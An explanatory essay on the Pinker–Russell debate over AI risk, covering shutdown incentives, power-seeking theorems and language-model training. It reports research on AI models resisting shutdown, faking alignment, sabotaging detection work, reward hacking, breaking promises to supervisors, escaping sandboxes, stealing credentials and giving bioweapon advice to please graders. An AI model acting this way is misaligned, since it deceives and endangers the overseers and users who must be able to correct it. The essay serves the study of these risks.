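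### When the machine doubts the human

Neth's main criticism concerns the bottom row of the table. Rob does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that Alice's answer is misleading. She might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. Neth shows that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, as long as Rob is confident enough beforehand.

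Deferring to Alice can leave Rob worse off, even though free information should never make a rational agent worse off on average. This is because Rob also gives up the option of hearing her refuse and booking anyway. Suppose she is wrong 2 percent of the time. If Rob may listen and then do as it likes, it expects 40, because it will book regardless of what she says. If it has to obey her, it expects slightly less. A machine can therefore have good reason to listen to people without having any reason to let them decide.

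Neth also questions whether the machine would seek the information. The proof that learning is valuable assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Correct updating also takes so much computation that a real machine could at best approximate it.

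One answer to Neth is that a machine should sometimes overrule an unreliable human, as with the toddler. Neth accepts this when the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But people turned to uncertain machines because they couldn't write down a correct objective, and writing down correct initial beliefs about human preferences may be just as hard. In Neth's example, a machine confident in its plan to stop climate change goes ahead without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange. Russell's design still gives a machine a reason to defer to humans, which a fixed objective does not, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer.

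Other work suggests that the difficulty is general. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

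*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulation in which a learner, called the child, earns its own rewards plus a reward for caring, and an overseer, called the mother, can interrupt it. When the reward for caring falls below about 82 percent of the child's own reward, the child does better by switching the mother off. Nobody gave the child an aversion to oversight, but this is a toy world whose designers chose the rewards and supplied the action that disables the mother.

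### Power as a wide choice of futures

A single example can't show how common such incentives are. To find out, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fixed the environment and varied the objective. They cite the conversation between Pinker and Russell as one place where people have suggested that the fear of power-seeking comes from anthropomorphism, but their proofs don't involve human motives.

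They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible objectives. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states is better can expect 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. Power in this sense means having options, and it need not involve authority over anyone.

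Most objectives favor avoiding shutdown. For example, suppose a robot can end up in one of four lasting states, one in which it is off and three in which it is still running. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 orders, and the off state has the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. With 99 running states and one off state, it would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of the orders.

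Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with the right symmetries. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed. If the player dies, the game stays in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards to these states therefore make it best not to die immediately. The result doesn't require the machine to value life, since Turner and colleagues also count rewards that make death the best outcome.

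They acknowledge the limits of their results. Their agents follow the best possible plan in a finite world they can fully observe, whereas real machines rarely find the best plan and see only part of the world. Their theorems also count every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers usually try to choose good ones, so 18 out of 24 is not the probability that a real robot would resist shutdown. They also don't establish when an agent that seeks power would take it from others. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

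The theorems show that a machine without humanlike drives could have a reason to avoid shutdown. They leave open whether the machines people build will have such a reason, because that depends on how people choose and train them.

### A machine with random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Instrumental divergence* (2024). He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asked what anyone could predict about its choices. He was responding to Bostrom's argument that goals such as survival and resources are useful for so many purposes that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

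Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would delay the delivery.

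Gallow then proves that in any single decision between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. If one act keeps Sia running and the other shuts it down, Sia is as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on. The apparent conflict with Turner and colleagues comes from how the options are described. In the four-state example, three of the outcomes involve staying on, whereas Gallow compares one act with one other. He also allows Sia to care about everything that follows from each act, including what happens in the world after it shuts down.

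With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow does find three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples with three acts, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 percent.
- In many decisions, Sia is more likely than not to keep its current desires, because an agent with different desires would make choices that the present Sia likes less.
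- Other things being equal, Sia tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for any of four others, today's prize has only a one in five chance of being its favorite.

The last of these resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow argues that it differs from a bias toward survival. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, a Sia that commits to a plan in advance will probably play. The example is contrived, but it shows that the connection between keeping options open and surviving depends on the situation. In ordinary settings, an agent that is switched off has no more choices to make, so keeping its options open usually means staying on.

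A machine's bias toward keeping its desires is the one most relevant to Russell, since people who want to correct a machine may have to change its objective. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper whose co-authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this bias, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

Gallow concluded that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. A bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely, and he found no general bias toward acquiring resources. But he didn't prove that a superintelligent machine would be safe. He assigned no probabilities to the decisions it might face, and he set aside the possibility that training a machine for a task would make the machine want to perform that task.

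Russell's argument concerns a machine with an assigned task, so an average over random desires can neither confirm nor refute it. The answer depends on whether staying on and gaining resources would help with that particular task. MIRI's 2014 reply to Pinker gives the example of a machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computing power always helps with that, and people who might interrupt the calculation are an obstacle. A machine on the milk errand has very little use for more computing power or protection from people.

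Pinker's advice to build tools for specific problems makes sense on this account, because a machine with a short task and limited powers has little to gain from resisting. Russell's worry is strongest when people want a machine to pursue a broad objective for years and adapt to obstacles. Experimenters have reported current language models interfering with their own shutdown, but a major confound is that the instructions were ambiguous about whether to put finishing the task or allowing shutdown first.

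## Whether the argument fits today's AI and avoids anthropomorphism

The coffee robot, the cancer machine and the town planner all have an objective that somebody wrote down. Pinker and Russell took this for granted in 2020, and argued about how badly people would write it. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell mentioned Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion of starting with a child program and training it into an adult, but he was explaining how machines improve with experience. Neither man asked what goals such a program might develop. As late as 2022, Russell wrote that the dangerous objectives would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted".

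Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, don't fit this description well, so it is unclear how far Russell's argument applies to them. They also make it harder for him to claim that he isn't attributing human psychology to machines. If nobody wrote a model's goals, anyone who says it has goals is inferring them from its behavior and may be anthropomorphizing.

### How a language model gets its behavior

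A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how developers train one, using ChatGPT as the example.

Training begins with imitation. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. When "birthday" follows "happy", the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave "birthday" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this across the training text, which for the early ChatGPT was several hundred billion words.

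Developers then train the model on thousands of sample conversations, in which one paid person plays the user and another plays the machine. Next, people rank different answers to the same question by qualities such as accuracy and politeness. A second model learns from these rankings to score any answer. In the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being the one people prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward higher-scoring answers.

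Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an openly documented version of this training from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The model's reward gave a weight of 4 to passing the tests and 1 to setting out its reasoning in the right format.

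| Stage | What the training score measures | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | How well the model predicts the next word | Which of the writers' purposes it picks up |
| Sample conversations | How closely it matches the sample answers | How it behaves in conversations unlike the samples |
| Human rankings | How much people are likely to approve | Whether it is right where people can't tell |
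| Checkable tasks | Whether an automatic check accepts the result | How it got the result |

Every stage of training has a stated objective, so the standard model still describes training. But the objective belongs to the training process, which uses it to adjust the parameters. A traditional chess program has the rule for checkmate in its code and applies it during play. A finished language model has no such rule, only whatever tendencies scored well during training.

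A mistake can therefore arise in two places. The score may differ from what people want, as it did when OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for answers that users liked, or the model may learn to aim at something other than the score. Researchers call these the problems of outer and inner alignment, and Russell's argument in 2020 was about the outer one. A more literal King Midas problem also arises when an agent follows the words of a user's request instead of the intention behind them.

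### Russell's revision

Russell changed his argument in 2023. He told senators that language models "may be forming their own objectives", and that nobody had a way to find out what those were.

Russell reasoned that people choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them, so a system that learns to imitate their words may also pick up their purposes. He compared this to the way a model trained on a mixture of languages learns a separate mode for each. He expected language models to learn goal-seeking modes in a similar way, with something in the conversation activating one of them.

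His example was a conversation between the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. Sydney wrote that it loved Roose and that he should leave his wife. It kept returning to the subject when he tried to discuss garden rakes and programming languages. Russell thought something had activated a "marry me" goal. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

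One strange conversation is weak evidence, since a model could produce it by continuing a familiar kind of love story. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found better evidence that text can shape what a model does. They further trained models on documents that merely discussed reward hacking, and the models then did more or less of it depending on the documents. They used far more of this text than training data would normally contain on one subject, so the effect of ordinary text may be smaller.

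In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), for a Senate forum that December, Russell still called the King Midas problem "the most obvious failure mode" of the standard model. But he thought the situation with language models was worse, because people don't know the models' objectives and the models "may absorb all-too-human goals" from the text they imitate.

In his talks that year, Russell explained why some human goals are more worrying than others. If someone wants a river to be clean, it doesn't matter who cleans it. But someone who wants to drink a cup of coffee or rule the world isn't satisfied if a machine does it instead. A machine that imitates people could pick up goals of this second kind, with itself as the one who drinks the coffee or rules the world. Russell designed his household robot to avoid this, but training a machine to imitate people doesn't prevent it.

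The revision helps Russell answer Pinker, who found it absurd that clever engineers would write a foolish objective. If a model picks up its aims from text, nobody has to write one. Developers also train language models to copy people, and the models copy more than the useful parts, which weakens Pinker's argument that engineers have no reason to copy human ambition. Pinker could fairly reply that copying what ambitious people write is different from having their drives.

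The revision also weakens part of Russell's original argument, which assumes a machine that pursues one ranking of futures and sacrifices whatever the ranking omits. He now says that a language model's goals need not even be consistent, so it might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Such a machine could do a good deal of harm, but it is less likely to push the world to an extreme, because its aims change with the conversation.

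### A correct objective and a wrong aim

Researchers had already shown on a small scale that a machine can learn the wrong aim even when its objective is right. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, happens when a system learns an aim that fits its training examples but differs from the intended one in new situations.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

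Both aims earned the same reward during training. Over 1,000 levels with the coin at the end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would each collect up to 1,000 coins. If the coin were somewhere else in 20 of those levels, the agent that runs right could miss those 20 coins, and training could then favor the agent that seeks the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

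Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* and concluded that a correct specification doesn't guarantee a correct goal, so careful wording may not be enough. Pinker's advice to test holds up better, since a single level with the coin in the middle exposes the fault. But the tester has to suspect that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. That is easy in a simple game. It is much harder to list everything that happened to occur together in a language model's training, for the same reason that people can't list everything they care about.

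### What it means to say a machine has a goal

People naturally say that the CoinRun agent "wanted" to reach the end of the level. Nobody thinks this small network felt desire, so the word needs a justification that doesn't depend on feelings.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). People can predict what an object will do from physics, or from what its designer built it to do, as they do with an alarm clock. They can also take the intentional stance, treating the object as a rational agent and predicting that it will act on the beliefs and desires it should have. Nobody can predict a chess computer's next move by following the current through its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by asking what a player who wants to win would do. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behavior reliably and across many situations, the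 system really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

On this view, Russell can talk about a machine's goals without bringing in human feelings. If we say the CoinRun agent's goal was to reach the right-hand end, we are predicting that it will go there even when the coin is moved, and it does. Pinker accepts the word "goal" too. In 2020 he credited the computational sciences with showing that goals can be understood "in terms of control and cybernetics and feedback". He objects when people assume that a machine with goals will also have a lust for power.

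But the defense works only if the goal predicts what the system does in new situations. Assuming that a chess program wants to win predicts its moves in thousands of games, while assuming that the chatbot wanted to marry him predicts a few pages of one conversation. In a 2023 article for The Atlantic, Dennett himself warned that people can hardly resist taking the stance toward anything that seems to talk sensibly. He argued that this makes machines that pass for people dangerous.

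*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticized loose mental language in research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. It compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Those studies produced exciting anecdotes, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs had followed a teacher's prompting or copied the teacher's signs. Summerfield and colleagues thought AI researchers were making similar mistakes by overattributing human traits, relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and working without a clear theory of scheming. They wanted better experiments, and did not claim to have shown that the risk is unreal.

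Russell's use of Sydney is open to all of these criticisms. In the same testimony, he was much more cautious about the word "answering", warning that ChatGPT "may not be answering questions in the usual sense". Among his evidence was an exchange in which it said that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other. It is hard to see how a model without a coherent picture of the world could pursue an objective in it for long. Models have become far more coherent since then, so Russell's talk of objectives is easier to defend now than when he introduced it.

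### Models that learn to please the grader

A better experiment would change one thing that a supposed goal depends on and check whether the behavior changes with it. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, did this in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether models learn to do what people want or what is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores their work.

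The problem is the same as in CoinRun. As long as the grader rewards what people want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows people. To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. In these, OpenAI's grader rewards one style of programming, and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
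2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the style in question.

If the first copy uses a style in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap in the grader's favor is 30 points. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was the right answer. The experiment needed an opposing party because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to generalize it to others.

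The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, not just to authority in general.

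The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The model's belief about the grader changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in training, but only 16 early on.

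The study answers several of Summerfield's complaints because it has controls and defines its subject without relying on what a model writes about itself. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests it showed the model trained to please users leaning slightly toward the grader. The growth in o3's gap was clear on some programming tests and uncertain on others. OpenAI never released these versions of o3, so the results don't show how the finished model behaves.

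In one example, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. The model understood the request and bore the user no ill will, but it followed the grader's preference instead. That is close to Russell's second account of AI danger, except that nobody gave the model the objective of pleasing its grader. It learned that objective in training, because every graded task rewards pleasing the grader. The method can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

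### Narrow training and broad hostility

Other experiments have produced models that sound much more like the villain of the first account. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, power or the human race. They then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans.

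The control conditions make this hard to dismiss. A model trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Both models trained on insecure code learned to write it, so the difference must come from what writing it implied about the assistant. A helpful assistant would supply insecure code for a class, but a malicious or careless one would slip it into someone's program without telling them.

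At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also had this effect, although a reward is only a number and contains no description of a villain. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had already learned the villain character from text.

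They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, each responding to a recognizable kind of text. One feature corresponded to a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In some models that wrote out their reasoning, the text included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

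In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this with four openly available models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 percent of the test questions. Models trained on good advice almost never did. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 produced megalomaniacal statements such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me", and suppressing it brought the rate of misaligned answers close to 1 percent. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reported similar rates of 27 percent after training on medical or sports data and 34.5 percent after training on financial data.

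Pinker had mocked people who imagine a machine as a megalomaniac, but this model talked like one. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind this behavior, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, whereas training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The evidence therefore doesn't show that films like *The Terminator* taught models to be evil.

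These results don't fit Russell's four premises either. In his argument, a machine does harm because the harm raises its score, but praising the enslavement of humanity did nothing to raise the score of a model trained to write insecure code. Russell also set aside the idea of a spontaneously evil machine, partly because engineers would have no way to work on it. But hostile talk is fairly easy to produce, and engineers can work on it, as Wang and colleagues did when they used about 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code.

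Whether to call this malice depends on how well the word predicts what the model does. Even after training on insecure code, GPT-4o answered most of the selected questions without hostility, so "it hates people" predicts its behavior much less reliably than "it wants to win" predicts a chess program's. But the training also made "it is a helpful assistant" a less reliable prediction, and an account that left out hostility altogether would not have led anyone to expect the bank robbery.

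### Cheating in training, with and without malice

Betley's models had learned from deliberately bad examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked whether something similar could happen by accident in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used either invented documents or hints in the prompt to tell a model about some ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that everything had gone well. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where these cheats could work.

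As the model learned to cheat, its behavior also got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked for help with a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned. In one case, it wrote privately that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

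The researchers prevented most of this without stopping the cheating. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time it could, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. This matches Betley's result with code requested for teaching purposes. The reward was the same with or without the permission, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

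Reward hacking does not reliably produce the effect. Wang and colleagues had found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly misaligned. Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models. Most learned to cheat, but misalignment varied widely. One of the worst had an average misalignment rate of 12.8 percent over six tests, but nearly 11 of those points came from a single test of whether a model will frame a colleague. In one set of runs, the largest model became less misaligned.

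Anthropic's next study found behavior closer to that of Russell's original machine. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training tasks that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It did so even after describing the systems as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when it predicted that this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorized attack in these simulations.

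The model's written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or getting a high score, and the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. So cheating in training can teach a model to do serious harm without the model expressing any hostility to people or showing the drive to survive that Russell expects of a machine with a long-running objective. One of the researchers added that ordinary tests of the model's behavior gave very little sign that anything was wrong.

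## How large the harm could be and how much attention it deserves

At the end of the 2020 conversation, Pinker accepted that wrong objectives cause real harm, whether people wrote them or a model learned them, but he denied that they threaten humanity as a whole. He doubted that a machine could do enough to cause a global catastrophe, and he thought that worrying about one had downsides of its own.

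### What a machine could know

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker said that in many discussions of superintelligence, you could replace the word with "magic" or "miracle" and the sentence would read the same. He said people imagine a machine that cures cancer or solves war in the Middle East but don't explain how it would. He repeated that a real machine would have to learn from experiments, which faster computing doesn't speed up.

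Suppose a research project needs one year of thinking and four years of experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would finish the thinking in about nine hours, but the project would still take four years. This delay is a good argument against the idea that a machine could become all-knowing overnight, but a weaker one against the idea that it could become dangerous over several years. That is partly because many experiments can run at once, as in Russell's cancer example, and because the machine would start with everything people have already written down.

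Pinker had also argued that people's chaotic reactions would limit the machine as well as its testers. But the people opposing the machine would face the same chaos. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, yet a general with a reliable three-day forecast has an advantage over one without. To do great harm, a machine would need to predict events better than the people trying to stop it, but not perfectly, for as long as its plan took.

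Pinker concluded that a machine built to pursue generic goals would probably make stupid errors, and that people therefore shouldn't give it power. Russell could agree. But an error-prone machine is safe only if people don't give it power, so Pinker's doubts about superintelligence don't remove the danger by themselves.

### From Go to the real world

Russell started from the board game Go, which machines already played far better than people, and asked what makes it easier than real life. He did not claim that a machine could know everything.

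A Go player can see the whole board and knows all the rules. The player has a couple of hundred legal moves on each turn, and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves. In the real world, much of what matters is hidden, and people have to learn many of the rules as they go. They also have far more choices. Russell estimated that a person has about 600 muscles and could activate each about ten times a second. That makes 6,000 basic actions a second, or nearly two trillion over a ten-year plan. People do make plans that last for years, though not at that level of detail.

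Russell said that AI researchers who have mastered Go look for general methods that still work when one of the game's simplifying assumptions no longer holds, rather than moving on to chess with three queens. One example is state estimation, working out hidden facts from observations gathered over time. If researchers can drop the assumptions without the machine playing worse, they will get closer to one that makes better real-world decisions than people. Speed would add to its advantage. Russell compared its opponents to the Iraqi army in the first Gulf War, which he said was paralyzed because the American-led forces made decisions faster than it could respond.

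This argument describes a route to a powerful machine but doesn't prove that researchers can complete it, and Russell said there was a long way to go. His list also left out another reason Go is easy: the winner is clear, so a machine can play millions of games and learn from each result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

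Pinker's point about experiments helps explain the gap, because real-world tasks seldom have a quick, clear score. But the gap is in current systems, and Russell's argument was about what researchers might build by the end of the century.

### An optimizer made of people

Russell's other answer to Pinker, the comparison with the fossil fuel industry, didn't depend on machines that don't exist yet. Pinker had preferred the simpler explanation that people want convenient energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

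Economists call damage that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a company makes a profit of $50 on each load of coal it sells, and burning the coal does $80 of damage to other people. The company's objective includes the $50 profit but not the $80 of damage, so it keeps selling although each load leaves the world $30 worse off. If a government taxed each load at $80, the company would stop selling, even if the people in it were no wiser or kinder than before.

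Russell thought the industry had outwitted everyone else because a corporation can combine the work of many people into complex plans, as the United States did when it put a person on the moon. He added that individual employees' preferences matter little, and that their roles in the company shape those preferences. In Pinker's explanation, no one had to be outwitted, because customers wanted the energy and the industry sold it to them.

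Even on Pinker's account, the example of the fossil fuel industry weakens his argument about the limits of machines. The industry changed the whole planet's climate without miraculous knowledge or the ability to foresee everyone's reactions. An optimizer that falls far short of superintelligence can therefore do global harm if enough people rely on it.

The example is much weaker evidence for human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The damage has built up over more than a century, and governments can still tax companies, regulate them and break them up, though they have been slow to do so.

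### Killer gerbils

Pinker also objected to an argument he attributed to people who study existential risk. The argument is that extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later, so the loss would be practically infinite, and even a tiny chance of it deserves attention now.

The calculation multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. Suppose 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future if humanity survives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. By this standard, a project that removed that chance would be more valuable than one certain to save 5,000 people today.

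Pinker pointed out that the same calculation works for anything that isn't logically impossible. He asked whether people should take steps against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils that will nibble everyone to death". If someone called this preposterous, a defender of the calculation could reply that the probability may be tiny but the stakes are enormous. This is a good objection, because a method that can justify spending any amount on any imaginable disaster can't help us decide which ones to guard against.

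Russell asked whether Pinker would dismiss the concern so quickly if people were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in producing such gerbils. He rejected the comparison because people are trying very hard to build powerful AI and nobody is trying to breed the gerbils. He did not defend the calculation with tiny probabilities.

The chance of a catastrophe from AI is the chance that people build a sufficiently powerful machine, multiplied by the chance that such a machine would cause a catastrophe. The heavy spending on AI that Russell cites in his reply is a reason to think the first chance is not tiny. It is much weaker evidence about the second, because investment in a technology doesn't show that the technology is deadly. Spending alone also doesn't resolve Pinker's main doubts, which were about what people would build and how they would control it.

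However, if the overall risk is more than minute, the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on counting the huge number of future people. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The gerbil example therefore discredits one argument for worrying about AI, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is as small as the risk from gerbils.

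### The worry budget

Pinker complained that "we are misallocating our worry budget and our intellectual resources." Speaking in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, he wanted clever people to work on the undisputed and unsolved problems of climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease. He also gave examples of worries that had turned out to be wrong, such as the fear in the 1970s that the world would run out of petroleum, when the problem now, he said, is that there is too much of it.

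Pinker's best evidence that fear can be harmful was nuclear power. He argued that if other countries had built as much of it as France did, they would have gone a long way toward solving climate change. He thought accidents had scared people away from it far more than the harm justified. He said that Three Mile Island killed no one and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. He also thought worst-case fears had led governments to overregulate or ban genetically modified crops.

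Russell drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He agreed that it could produce cheap, reliable electricity with little carbon dioxide, but he blamed its decline on the industry paying too little attention to the risks before Chernobyl. He also pointed out that Japan's nuclear industry failed even though it was sophisticated and concerned about safety. He rejected the idea that people who worry about AI must be against it, since a nuclear engineer can point out a design flaw without being against electricity.

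Both lessons could be right, since an industry can neglect a danger and the public can then overreact to the accident. If the public tends to overreact, as Pinker thinks, people who want the benefits of AI have another reason to prevent its first serious accident.

Climate change is also an awkward example for Pinker, because a risk he now wants people to concentrate on was once a remote speculation too. Russell said that people had pointed out the danger of fossil fuels a hundred years earlier and that nobody took them seriously. Being remote is therefore not a good enough reason to dismiss a risk, although people shouldn't act on every remote speculation, since some can be wrong, as the fear of running out of oil was.

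Russell did not ask anyone to stop working on climate change. He compared AI to synthetic biology, the design and building of new organisms, where scientists had thought about how to avoid creating new diseases while they continued their work. Neither Pinker nor Russell said how many people should work on AI risk, so it is hard to tell how much they disagreed.

### Similar forecasts

Russell's and Pinker's forecasts were closer to each other than the argument about gerbils makes them seem. Pinker was skeptical that AI would destroy humanity, and Russell did not find it particularly plausible, though neither gave a numerical estimate.

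Pinker relied on ordinary engineering to keep the outcome good, while Russell's forecast assumed that people would either make AI provably safe or restrict it. He used "provably safe" to mean that people would keep power over AI systems forever, however powerful the systems became. That is a much more demanding standard than things probably turning out well. He would also have less reason to be optimistic if his optimism led everyone else to stop taking the risk seriously.

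Russell thought his colleagues had begun to take the risk seriously. He quoted a letter from a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, who wrote that five years earlier everyone had thought Russell was nuts, but that he had been right.

### What AI researchers made of the argument

Surveys give better evidence than one letter. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers about Russell's argument. The group quotes the main passage of his 2014 comment for Edge, including the points about omitted variables and self-preservation, and asks, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

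In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses in 2022, a response rate of 17 percent. In October 2023 it invited authors from six leading conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent of those it could reach. Most questions went to a random part of the sample, and 1,322 people answered the one about Russell's argument:

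| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 13% |

Fifty-seven percent also thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI. Respondents were less sure that it was urgent. Thirty-one percent said working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, 39 percent said it was as valuable and 30 percent said it was less valuable.

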